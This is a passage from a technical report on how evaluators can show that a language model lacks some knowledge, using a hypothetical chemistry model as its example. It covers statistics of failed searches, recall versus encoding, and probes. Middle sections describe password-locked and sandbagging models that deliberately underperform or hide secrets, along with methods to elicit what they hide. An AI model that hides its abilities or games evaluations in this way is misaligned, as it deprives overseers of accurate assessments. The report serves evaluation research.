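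Survey statisticians measure this overlap with the intra-cluster correlation *ρ*, which is 0 if attempts within a group are unrelated and 1 if they always succeed or fail together. In groups of *m* attempts, the effective number of attempts is roughly the actual number divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. Kaur points out that safety benchmarks often consist of many variations on a few templates, and that even weak correlation substantially reduces the effective number of prompts. With groups of 25 and *ρ* = 0.1, a benchmark of 1,000 prompts has the statistical weight of about 290 independent ones.

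For a thousand rewordings of a single question with *ρ* = 0.5, the divisor is about 500, which leaves two effective attempts. Kaur cautions that this correction is only approximate when no attempt succeeds and recommends a beta-binomial model, in which the detection probability varies from one question to the next. If that probability averages 10%, a model that has the knowledge fails all thousand rewordings 47% of the time, about as often as it would fail all of seven independent questions. If the thousand attempts were independent, the chance would be less than one in 10⁴⁵.

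Drawing several answers to the same prompt creates the same difficulty. *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026), a study of two language models with tools, generated two responses from each template. Because these were not independent, the researchers also reported results that counted each template once, where the comparison was informative. Anyone can apply this cautious remedy. *HiBayES*, by Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, provides a fuller one, a statistical framework for evaluations in which answers belong to questions and questions belong to larger groups.

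Skilled testers can make the opposite mistake of treating every message in a long attempt as separate evidence. An expert may send a model a hundred messages, choosing each in light of the last reply. Kaur counts this as one trial, because a wrong turn at the start can affect everything that follows. A second trial means starting again with a different tester or random seed and carrying nothing over. One good campaign can still provide more evidence than a large benchmark. With the invented rates of 90% and 10% used earlier, a single failed campaign provides as much evidence as about 4,400 benchmark prompts used to distinguish a harm rate of one in 1,000 from one in 2,000.

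### What repetition cannot rule out

Petitot and colleagues searched ponds in three ways: they listened for calls at night, walked the banks with a torch, and swept the water with a net. Listening worked for frogs and toads but not for the newts in the same ponds, so someone who only listened could return every night for a year and learn nothing about newts.

A blind spot is a form of knowledge that a search method has no chance of revealing, however often the tester repeats it. Let *s* be the probability that the knowledge, if the model has it, sits in the method's blind spot. A model with the knowledge then fails *N* independent attempts with probability *s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *p*)^*N*, where *p* now applies only to knowledge outside the blind spot. As *N* grows, the second term shrinks to nothing and the first stays where it is. Putting this into Bayes' rule gives the probability that remains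 after endless failures:

P(model knows | endless failures) = *γs* / (*γs* + 1 − *γ*)

This formula and the figures that follow are this report's own calculation. The table uses invented values of *γ* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.2.

| Failed attempts | Probability of knowledge, no blind spot | Probability of knowledge, *s* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 9.7% | 16.4% |
| 20 | 1.1% | 9.9% |
| 50 | 0.001% | 9.1% |
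| 1,000 | practically 0% | 9.1% |

With the blind spot, the first 20 failures account for nearly all of the drop in probability, and the next 980 lower it by almost nothing. A regulator who wants the probability below 5% cannot achieve that with this method. The floor also depends heavily on the starting probability. If the regulator begins 90% sure that the model has the knowledge, the probability never falls below 47% with the same *s*.

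Even an unlimited number of failures cannot lower the odds below *s* times their starting value. To lower them further, a tester has to add a method that can find what the first one misses, as Petitot and colleagues did with torch and net. If a second method also has an *s* of 0.1, and its blind spot is unrelated to the first method's, the floor in the example falls from 9% to 1%. It stays at 9% if both methods miss the same things. For language models, possible blind spots include facts a model stores but cannot recall, skills it cannot describe, and conclusions it reaches only by combining facts or reasoning at length.

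Failed searches of the chemistry model can't be used to estimate *s*, because a blind spot and missing knowledge produce the same results. Testers have to estimate *s* on models they know have the knowledge, and even then a blind spot can be hard to tell from bad luck. Murn and Holloway saw vultures in 16 of their 17 occupied territories. They visited the other territory only five times, and at their average detection probability, five visits would miss the birds 31% of the time, so the lack of sightings there doesn't indicate a blind spot. With enough attempts on each model, the rule of three also applies to *s*. If a search finds the knowledge in all of 100 independent models that have it, *s* is below about 3% with 95% confidence, provided those models store the knowledge in the same ways as the model under test.

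## Asking questions: facts that are stored but not recalled

The cheapest way to search a language model is to ask it questions, in several wordings and with several sampled answers to each. Let *q* be the chance that one answer to a given prompt is correct. The chance of at least one correct answer in *k* samples, which researchers call pass@*k*, is then:

1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*

If *q* is 2%, eight samples have a 15% chance of including a correct answer, and 100 samples have an 87% chance. If *q* is 0.01%, even 1,000 samples have only about a 10% chance. A 95% chance requires about 3/*q* samples (the rule of three), which is 150 when *q* is 2% and 30,000 when it is 0.01%.

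Extra samples help only with the prompt the tester chose, and *q* may be very different for another prompt. In *Learned but Not Expressed*, for example, models readily gave solutions such as divine intervention on request, but never in the 300 ordinary trials.

### What models encode and what they recall

Calderon and colleagues used a language model to extract 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and write ten questions about each. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the band Love and Money with three former members of another band. Two of the ten questions supply the passage leading up to the fact, to test whether the model encodes it. Four questions omit the passage, to test whether the model knows the fact. Two of these ask for the bassist and two for the band. The last four questions are multiple-choice versions of these four.

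The researchers tested 13 models with and without written reasoning, which they call "thinking". They collected eight answers per question, about 4.5 million in all. They then sorted the facts into five profiles, using the earlier definitions of "encoded" and "known". The table shows the percentage of facts in each profile for two of the strongest models tested and two smaller ones, with 27 billion and one billion parameters.

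| Profile | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall: encoded, and known without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
| Recall with thinking: encoded, but known only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Recall failure: encoded, but not known even with thinking | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
| Encoding failure: neither encoded nor known | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 | 85.2 |
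| Inference without encoding: not encoded, but known with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encoded 95 to 98% of the facts, but without thinking they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them. In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40 to 65% of the facts they encoded but could not recall without it. It helped with fewer than 20% of the facts they did not encode, which suggests that thinking mostly brings out stored facts, though a model may derive some answers instead.

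The table also shows that failing to recall a fact can be weak evidence that a model lacks it. GPT-5 still encoded about 88% of the facts that it did not know without thinking. Gemma 3 1B encoded far fewer facts, but it recalled so few of them that its failures were almost no evidence of absence. It encoded 14.4% of all the facts and 13.6% of those it did not know. A looser test that accepted any correct answer would have found more encoded facts.

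The 95 to 98% figure does not apply to the chemistry model, because Calderon and colleagues chose facts that general-purpose models had probably seen in training. Their results on rare facts are more relevant, since any psychology in a chemistry company's documents is likely to be rare. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited fifth. It directly recalled only 63% of the encoded facts from the least-visited pages, compared with 85% from the most-visited.

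In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in OLMo 2, a family of models whose training data are public, so they could check what the models had seen. On rare facts, a probe of the models' activations scored 84% and the models' own output scored 54%. The two scores measure different things, so the difference is not a direct count of facts the models stored but failed to recall. The gap was also smaller in larger models.

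Thinking can help even with questions that need no reasoning. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) sampled up to 100 answers per question from three models, with thinking on and off. Thinking raised pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* answers is correct, throughout, and its advantage often grew with the number of samples. Part of the benefit came from extra computation. When the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated many times, its accuracy on one set of questions rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. More of the benefit came from the model recalling related facts as it thought, which made the answer easier to find.

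### Why the test for encoding can also miss facts

Calderon and colleagues infer what a model encodes from its answers to the passage questions, so these questions can also miss facts that the model has stored. If the model learned a fact from some other text, the Wikipedia passage may be a poor cue for recalling it.

The scoring rule, which requires more than half of the answers to be correct, can also miss facts. Suppose a model answers a passage question correctly 30% of the time. If the answer is hard to guess, the model probably has some knowledge of it, but it would pass the rule with eight samples only about 6% of the time. A rule that required only one correct answer in eight would still miss 43% of the facts that the model gets right 10% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that eight samples can barely detect success rates below about 10%.

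A high score on this test is therefore better evidence that a model encodes a fact than a low score is that it doesn't, although a long passage may sometimes help a model guess. The 85% of facts listed as encoding failures for Gemma 3 1B may include many that its parameters do encode.

### Correct answers that never appear in 1,000 samples

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for knowledge that does not show up in a model's answers. They used about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and three models with seven to nine billion parameters: Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one if it had not appeared. They then measured knowledge by how well a scoring method ranked the answers:

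*K* = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer)

They calculated *K* from the models' output, using the probability of producing each answer and the probability of judging it true, and also from a probe of the models' activations. On average, the probe's *K* was 40% higher than the best result from the output. This is a relative difference, so a rise from 0.50 to 0.70 would count as 40%. The gap was 14% for Llama, 48% for Mistral and 57% for Gemma. A smaller experiment on a model with 32 billion parameters found a gap of 12.5%.

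One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma's most probable answer was "BMW". The dataset's answer, "Volvo Buses", never appeared in 1,000 samples, though "Volvo" did. The candidate answers formed eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. Gemma was more likely to produce the correct answer in three pairs, while the probe ranked the correct answer higher in all eight.

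For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model had never produced it. By the rule of three, 1,000 failures show only that *q* is probably below 0.3%, so they don't rule out this kind of knowledge.

Ranking the correct answer first is easier than producing it, and a probe can occasionally get the ranking right by luck. But the probe probably did not learn the answers from its own training, because the test questions were about different people and products. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) argues that most such "hidden" knowledge is already in a model's output probabilities, although a tester who reads only the answers would still miss it.

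### Starting the answer for the model

Sometimes a model can complete an answer that it fails to begin. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, tested this on 16 models by supplying the correct answer's first token (a short piece of text, often part of a word). This corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on English questions whose answers had at least two tokens.

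The cue also gives away information. A model told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics begins with "P" might guess Paris. The researchers therefore gave four of the models correct and incorrect first tokens that suited the same type of answer and to which the model had assigned similar probabilities. The models continued the correct one more confidently in 60 to 67% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance. This preference is modest, so some of the corrected answers were probably guesses. But when Llama 3.1 8B had 16 attempts with reasoning and no cue, it also correctly answered 77% of the questions that the cue had helped it get right.

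### The reversal curse

A model may recall a fact when asked in one direction but not in the other. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The model supplied the right name 96.7% of the time when given the description, but supplied the right description only 0.1% of the time when given the name. For facts taught with the name first, prompting with the description made the correct name no more probable than a random one. The effect also seemed to occur with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts.

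Results from multiple-choice questions suggest that the models failed to recall the fact, rather than that they never learned that its two halves belong together. In Calderon and colleagues' study, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when asked in the original direction and 74% in reverse. But when the models could choose from four options, the reverse questions were no harder, and nine of the 13 models did better on them.

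In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned six models on invented facts of the same kind. The table shows how well the models then gave or picked the name when given the description in a question.

| Order of the fact in training | Score on open questions | Score on four-option questions |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 0.3–3.9% | 65–78% |
| Description first | 85–94% | 22–31% |

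Each format missed facts that the other revealed. This may be because the models usually began with a name when they wrote out their reasoning. A model that learned "name, then description" can take each name offered, recall its description and look for a match. If it learned "description, then name", starting from the names does not help, and it does no better than guessing.

A model may not store the reverse of a fact at all. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, trained small models with methods that overcome the curse. Inside those models, a fact and its reverse looked like separate entries rather than one fact that could be read both ways. This casts some doubt on the idea that the curse is purely a recall failure, but a failed question still does not show that the knowledge is absent. A model that has stored the fact in either direction has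 the knowledge, and a tester who asks only in the other direction will miss it.

### Which questions to ask the chemistry model

Suppose one of the chemistry company's laboratory manuals contains the sentence "Confirmation bias is the tendency to read an instrument as showing what one expects." If the testers described the tendency and asked for its name, the model might have failed because of the reversal curse. They should test the same fact in several formats:

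- Open questions in both directions, asking what confirmation bias is and what name psychologists give to this tendency.
- The passage that leads up to the sentence in the manual, for the model to complete. The company has its training documents, so it can use the exact text that the model learned from.
- Multiple-choice questions in both directions, with the order of the options shuffled.
- Open questions with the first token of the answer supplied, alongside a comparison using incorrect first tokens.

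The testers should sample many answers in each format, with thinking on and off. They should also tell the model to think step by step, since *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that by default, reasoning models do not recall facts as well as they can.

Trying new question formats is probably more useful than trying more rewordings. Calderon and colleagues compared wording close to the source with more natural wording in 104 statistical tests and found no significant differences. The tests compared only overall results for two clear wordings, so wording might still matter for a particular fact.

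The company can find out how much the formats miss by trying them on chemistry facts that appear only once or twice in its training documents. Common facts would make the search seem more effective than it is. The company would also have to estimate how many of the rare facts the model has stored. Suppose, with invented numbers, that plain questions bring out 40% of the stored rare facts and all the formats together bring out 80%. A regulator who began 50% sure that the model had stored a particular psychological fact should still be 17% sure after every format failed.

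Even if no format elicits a correct answer to any question, the testers have covered only the facts they thought to ask about. The model may also have stored facts that none of these formats brings out, like the answers that never appeared in 1,000 samples. These formats, like the company's original 200 questions, do not test whether the model can influence staff.

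## Fine-tuning the model, and trying the methods on planted knowledge

When every question format has failed, a tester with access to the model's parameters can still fine-tune it. Prompting works only if somebody thinks of the right prompt, but fine-tuning on examples of good answers can work even if the tester doesn't know why the model was failing. If the chemistry model answers every question with a list of reagents, fine-tuning it on a few ordinary answers would probably stop this, and any knowledge of psychology it has might then show in its answers to questions outside the fine-tuning examples.

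Outside testers may not have the access needed to fine-tune a model. *Seamless Deception* (2026), a study of models that conceal what they know, reports that auditors cannot reliably check a model if they can only send it questions, and recommends giving them the parameters.

### What has to be true for fine-tuning to work

A model underperforms if it does worse in a test than it would in use. In its essay on elicitation, Redwood Research identifies two assumptions that a developer makes by relying on fine-tuning to correct this:

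1. The training signal penalises underperformance. The signal is whatever measure the training algorithm tries to improve. If the model learns by imitating examples, the examples have to be at least as good as the model's own best work. If it learns by reinforcement, which means trying out answers and receiving rewards for the better ones, the graders have to recognise which answers are better.
2. Training then removes the underperformance that it penalises.

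Both can fail for ordinary reasons. Human demonstrations may be worse than the model's own best strategy. In one set of research-engineering tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts. An agent trained to copy the experts would check less often, even though frequent checking suited it, and its score might fall.

Good demonstrations are also expensive, so a developer may have too few of them for training to work. Even with plenty, training may not correct rare failures. If a model underperforms on only three tasks out of 1,000, correcting those three hardly changes the average that training optimizes, even if one of them is dangerous.

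A model may gain some abilities without being trained on them directly. For example, a model trained on tasks that last a few days might also be able to learn from experience over a month. If nobody can get training to work on month-long tasks, developers cannot rely on fine-tuning to bring out the ability to do them. Reinforcement learning also rewards only what the model tries, so it cannot reward a good strategy that never appears among the model's attempts.

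A model may also underperform deliberately, or behave differently because it recognises a test. Fine-tuning can correct this too, but a tester cannot assume it has.

### Password-locked models

Researchers plant knowledge in a model and see which methods find it, to learn what a search method misses. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) describes models trained to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. The researchers used the password to measure what each model could do, then tried to restore that performance without it.

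On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because the algorithm can learn much less from a one-letter answer than from a page of code.

The quality of the training signal mattered a great deal. Demonstrations from a weaker model, Llama 7B, raised the locked models above Llama's own level but often left them far below what they could do with the password, however many demonstrations they received. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden coding ability but did worse on mathematics, because the locked model was imitating a model so bad at mathematics that there was rarely a correct solution to reward. Combining the two kinds of training may help. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak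 Supervision* found that this reliably restored performance in mathematics, science and coding, even when the supervisors could not fully check the answers.

The choice of fine-tuning examples also mattered. When Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned a locked model on one branch of mathematics, its performance in the other branches also recovered. Training on a subject that had never been locked restored much less performance.

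### Methods that failed on planted skills and secrets

In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) compared fine-tuning with prompting and with activation steering, in which a tester alters the model's activations while it runs. They used password-locked models and a new kind they built to be harder to unlock. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability in both kinds, and steering failed. On a code-writing task, only fine-tuning worked on the harder kind.

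*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) reports better results from a different form of steering. Instead of adding a fixed amount to the activations, this method sets one component of them to the value it takes when the model is performing well. On eleven password-locked models, it closed 94 to 101% of the gap between locked and unlocked scores on multiple-choice questions. It also closed 94% and 99% of the gap on two of the models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released, but only 44% on a third, and it failed on the harder kind of model. The 2025 result therefore showed only that one form of steering had failed.

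Le and colleagues needed recordings of each model's activations while it was performing well. For the password-locked models, they got these by supplying the password. A regulator who has never seen the chemistry model answer a psychology question correctly may have no such recording.

While these experiments hid skills, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) hid pieces of information in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. One model gave hints about a secret word without saying it, another followed an encoded instruction in its prompt, and a third had learned the user's gender. The researchers trained each model not to reveal its secret when asked directly. A smaller language model then tried to guess each secret from what a search method had produced.

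Two methods had success rates above 90% on the encoded instruction and the user's gender, though guessing the gender would be right half the time. In one, the tester writes the opening of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model continue. In the other, the tester has the model write the user's next message instead of its own. Both methods, like nearly all the others, did poorly on the secret word because the training had strongly suppressed that English word. Asking for it in another language helped. Three other methods were largely ineffective: adding random noise to the activations, sampling more random answers, and filling the prompt with conversations in which an assistant gives secrets away.

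### The same methods on knowledge that nobody planted

Some models hold natural knowledge that their developers have trained them to suppress. Chinese developers train their models to censor politically sensitive subjects, such as the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. The Qwen3 models usually answer questions about these subjects falsely or evasively, but occasionally answer correctly. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) asked two Qwen3 models 90 such questions and checked the answers against more than 1,500 facts. The table compares their results with those for the planted secrets.

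| Method | Planted secrets (Cywiński and colleagues) | Censored facts (Casademunt and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| The tester starts the model's reply | Over 90% success on two of three secrets | Brought out more true facts |
| The model writes the user's next message | Over 90% success on two of three secrets | Less honest than the answers to plain questions |
| The prompt contains example conversations | Largely ineffective | Among the best methods |
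| Fine-tuning on general examples of honesty | Not tested | Among the best methods |

A regulator who chose methods by their success on the planted secrets would have picked one that made results worse on the censored facts and rejected one of the best. The comparison is rough because the models and example conversations differed, but it is a reason not to assume that a method's success rate in one setting will hold in the other.

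Fine-tuning had its largest effect on the smaller Qwen3 model. Over ten answers to each question, the share of facts it got right rose from 26% to 73%. The training examples had nothing to do with the censored subjects, so they cannot have taught the model these facts. No method eliminated all false answers. The 73% is not a detection probability, because the list of facts came from a different, uncensored model, and nobody knows how many of the remaining facts Qwen3 has stored.

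### How far success on planted knowledge can be trusted

When researchers plant knowledge in a model, they know it is there, so they can estimate how often a method detects it. But most of the experiments are too small to give a precise estimate. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, describe an exercise at AISI in which one team prepared five models, two of them with hidden abilities, and another team had to identify those two. A single correct demonstration of the test task restored full performance in both. However, two successes out of two are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 78% on such models. Taylor and colleagues say that they cannot estimate a detection rate from this exercise.

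Le and colleagues succeeded with roughly eleven models out of eleven. That would lower that limit to 24% if the models were independent, but they were not, because the same researchers locked them all in much the same way.

Planted knowledge may be stored differently from natural knowledge, and a larger sample would not settle whether it is. Researchers usually plant knowledge by fine-tuning a finished model, and Greenblatt and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that such training makes shallow changes that are easy to undo. They tested this on very small models. Models that had learned to hide an ability from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to recover it as models taught to hide it afterwards. The amounts were still small, which is reassuring, but the task was a toy one.

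Planting knowledge can also leave traces that make a method for finding it look better than it is. For an early draft of their study, Cywiński and colleagues trained two of their models without mixing in unrelated conversations. The models' activations became biased towards the secrets, and methods that read activations were unrealistically successful at finding the secret word. Adding ordinary conversations to the training data reduced the problem.

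Another limit, which Redwood Research points out, is that researchers can only test whether a method restores as much performance as they can observe in some other way, such as by typing in the password. If nobody can bring out an ability by any means, researchers can't use it to test a search method.

### Teaching the model what it was supposed to reveal

Fine-tuning can miss knowledge that a model has, but it can also add knowledge that the model lacked. In the AISI exercise, the team looking for hidden abilities classified one model in five correctly before it could use training, and two in five afterwards. Training sometimes improved the models that were hiding nothing, which was part of the difficulty. If the chemistry model begins to answer questions about grief after training on 500 worked answers about grief, it may have learned the subject from those answers.

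Fine-tuning can itself teach a model the answers, so Casademunt and colleagues trained on material that could not have done so. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, did the same with models that had been through unlearning, which is training meant to remove chosen knowledge. Training on unrelated data restored the models' performance almost completely, so unlearning had left most of the knowledge in place.

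In the AISI exercise, training on unrelated tasks did not restore the hidden abilities, but training on one example of the right task did. A tester may therefore need examples from the subject being tested, but those are also the most likely to teach the model that subject.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, found a way round this. They collected facts that are of no use in guessing one another, such as the years of separate events in the 20th century. After applying an unlearning method to all of them, they retrained the model on 628 of the facts and tested it on 157 others. Retraining could make the model willing to answer questions of this kind, but it could not supply the answers to the test. They measured the result as follows:

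Recovery rate = (test score of the unlearned model after retraining) / (test score of the original model after the same retraining)

For knowledge the model acquired in its original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% for all three unlearning methods. This rate slightly overstates the recovery because it counts lucky guesses. For example, if the original model scored 70% on four-option questions, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 62%. Guessing alone would score 25%, so the model would have regained about 81% of the original's lead over guessing. Even so, most of the supposedly removed knowledge was still in the model.

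Deeb and Roger also ran two checks worth copying by anyone who uses this method. The first tested whether retraining was itself teaching the test answers. They took a model that had never learned a set of randomly generated birthdays and retrained it on some of them. Its best score on the others was 31.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The second tested whether the method could find hidden facts. They taught a model birthdays using only the first half of its layers, then suppressed some of them by changing only the second half. The model's score on the suppressed birthdays fell to 35%, even though the facts were still in the first half. Retraining brought it back to 83%.

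The birthdays gave a different result when the researchers fine-tuned a whole model on them and then applied the ordinary unlearning methods. For two of the three methods, the recovery rate was below 35%, so the model did hardly better than one that had never learned the birthdays. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts added by fine-tuning are easier to erase. They tested only one set of such facts, but anyone who had tested these two methods only on planted birthdays would have concluded that they work.

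A low recovery rate does not prove that the knowledge is gone. If a model suppressed each fact separately, in a different part of the network, training it to give some of the answers might not help it give the others.

### Fine-tuning the chemistry model

The company's rewritten claim allows fine-tuning only on examples that contain no psychology. This prevents testers from teaching the model the subject, but the AISI result suggests that it could also fail to reveal hidden knowledge. The regulator should ask for a second test, in which testers train a copy of the model on some psychological facts and question it about others. They should give the same training to a comparison model whose earlier training included none of the facts. If both models improve equally, the training probably taught them something. If only the chemistry model improves, it probably had the knowledge already.

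The company can estimate how sensitive the test is by again using rare facts from its own chemistry documents. It would take facts that the model seems to have stored but that no question format brought out, fine-tune the model on half of them and test it on the rest. These facts are a better guide than a password-locked model because nobody planted them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that fine-tuning recovers 60% of the test facts. After every question format had failed, the regulator was still 17% sure that the model had stored a particular psychological fact. If fine-tuning failed too, the regulator could lower that to about 7%.

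The difficulty is finding psychological facts where knowing some doesn't help a model guess the others. The year of an experiment or the name of an effect would work. But the company's safety argument is about more general knowledge, and a model that learns from the training examples that people go along with a group may work out that they also defer to a manager. Skills are harder still, because practice on some problems helps with others. Deeb and Roger say that for this reason their method does not cover an ability such as coding, and the same problem applies to talking someone out of a safety check.

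## Reading the model's output probabilities and internal states

The searches described so far all rely on grading the text that a model writes. A tester with deeper access can also use the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens and the activations inside the network as it produces that text. These can reveal knowledge that never appears in an answer, but they can also miss knowledge the model has.

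### Probabilities that separate real events from invented ones

Researchers trained a small model, with 318 million parameters, on nothing but classical Chinese. They then gave it descriptions of real and invented historical events and measured its perplexity on each:

perplexity = exp[−(1/*n*) Σ log *p*(token *i* | the tokens before it)]

Here *n* is the number of tokens in the text, and perplexity is low when the model assigns those tokens high probabilities. Perplexity was 2.39 times as high for invented events as for real ones, with 92 events of each kind. It was 4.24 times as high for invented actions by real historical figures, which suggests that the model had learned facts about these people as well as a style of writing.

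The model's text gave no sign of this. When a prompt described the envoy Zhang Qian returning from India to present the art of flight, the model continued, "The Emperor was greatly pleased." It expressed doubt in 3.5% of its answers to questions outside its training material and in 8.3% of its answers to questions within it. The researchers attribute this to the model copying officials in classical texts, who profess ignorance out of courtesy. The perplexity gap appeared in six of the eight models they tested, across three languages. The exceptions were the two smallest Japanese models.

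Without asking the chemistry model any questions, a tester could compare its perplexity on "Tired people misread labels more often" and "Tired people misread labels less often", then do the same for many similar pairs. The sentences in each pair have to be nearly identical, because rare words and awkward phrasing also raise perplexity. If the true sentences don't have lower perplexity than the false ones, the result applies only to those sentences as worded.

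### How a probe works and what its failure means

A tester who has the model's parameters can build a probe in four steps:

1. Collect texts and label each one for the property of interest, such as "true" or "false".
2. Run the model on each text and record its activations, a list of numbers *h*, at a chosen layer and token.
3. Train a classifier on them. A linear probe computes P(true) = *σ*(*w*·*h* + *b*), where *σ* converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and training picks the weights *w* and the constant *b* that best fit the labels.
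4. Test the probe on new texts.

A common measure of success is the AUC, which is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen true text a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

If the score stays near 0.5, the test shows only that no classifier of that kind, trained on those labels at those layers, detected the property in those texts. A different choice of classifier, labels, layers or texts might have succeeded. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of finding a direction in the activations that points towards correct answers. One averages the change in activations when the correct answer is added to a bare question, and the other averages the difference in activations between correct and incorrect answers. At the same layer of Gemma 2 2B, the first method picked the right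 answer to multiple-choice science questions 27.6% of the time, and the second 66.5%. A tester who tried only the first would have concluded that the layer held almost no information about correctness.

The timing of a probe also matters, because a probe measures the activations a text produces, not everything stored in the parameters. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026), a readout of whether an answer was correct had an AUC of 0.741 at the end of the answer, and it became more informative once the researchers asked the model to judge that answer. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) found that the kinds of errors that probes make depend on the layer, the model and the data.

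Probes also transfer poorly between subjects. Orgad, Toker and colleagues found in *Language Models Know More Than They Show* (2025) that internal signs of truthfulness carry over only between tasks that need similar skills. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi found further limits on how universal these signs are in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026). In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues had difficulty extending earlier results to statements drawn from models' own answers. So a probe trained on true and false statements about chemistry may fail on statements about people even if the model knows which of them are true.

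### Information that a particular reader can use

In *A Theory of Usable Information under Computational Constraints* (2020), Xu, Zhao and colleagues made this dependence on the reader precise. The standard measure, Shannon's mutual information, asks how much the activations would tell an observer with unlimited computing power. Their measure, *V*-information, asks how much they tell the best observer in a chosen class *V*, such as the class of all linear probes:

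*I*_V(*X* → *Y*) = *H*_V(*Y* | ∅) − *H*_V(*Y* | *X*)

*H*_V(*Y* | *X*) = inf over *f* in *V* of E[−log₂ *f*[*X*](*Y*)]

- *X* is the activations and *Y* is the property, such as whether a statement is true.
- *f*[*X*](*Y*) is the probability that observer *f* gives to the actual value of *Y* after seeing *X*.
- *H*_V(*Y* | *X*) is the lowest average error, in bits, that observers in *V* can approach.
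- *H*_V(*Y* | ∅) is the same quantity for observers who see no activations.

Suppose two units, *A* and *B*, are independently 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a statement is true exactly when they differ. An observer can always tell whether the statement is true by comparing the units, so the mutual information between the units and the statement's truth is one bit. A linear probe can only give each unit a fixed weight. Any weight on *A* that helps when *B* is 0 does equal harm when *B* is 1, so the best linear probe assigns a probability of 50% every time. The *V*-information for linear probes is therefore zero, even though the two units together determine whether the statement is true.

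Suppose that a later layer keeps *A* and *B* and adds a unit for their product, *AB*. The sum *A* + *B* − 2*AB* is 1 when *A* and *B* differ and 0 when they match, so a linear probe at this layer can read the property perfectly. The later layer encodes the information in a form that a linear probe can use, without adding any new information in Shannon's sense.

A more powerful classifier can succeed even when the model lacks the knowledge being tested. If the activations encode the question "What is 37 times 89?", a powerful enough classifier could learn to do the multiplication itself, so its success would not show that the model can multiply. Testers therefore prefer simple classifiers, whose successes are easier to interpret, but these miss more of what the model knows.

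### The model that answered YES every time

In September 2026, researchers reported an experiment on Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters. They asked it whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed logically from its premises. Half the conclusions were valid, and the researchers had made each of the others invalid with a single change of meaning. The model answered YES to all 1,200, so its accuracy was 50%, the same as guessing.

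A linear probe separated the valid conclusions from the spoiled ones with an AUC of 0.96, even on logical structures that were absent from its training. Part of this came from how the conclusions sounded, since a probe that never saw the premises still scored 0.82. But when the spoiled conclusion kept the same words and swapped two roles, that second probe fell to 0.59, while the first scored 0.92. The model's activations must therefore have reflected whether the conclusion followed from the premises.

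The researchers then looked at the output margin, which is the model's score for YES minus its score for NO. The model answers YES whenever the margin is above zero. Valid conclusions usually had a larger margin than spoiled ones (AUC 0.89). However, every margin was above zero, by 4.6 standard deviations on average, so the model answered YES every time. Most of the knowledge had reached the output scores and was lost only when the model reduced the margin to a YES or NO answer.

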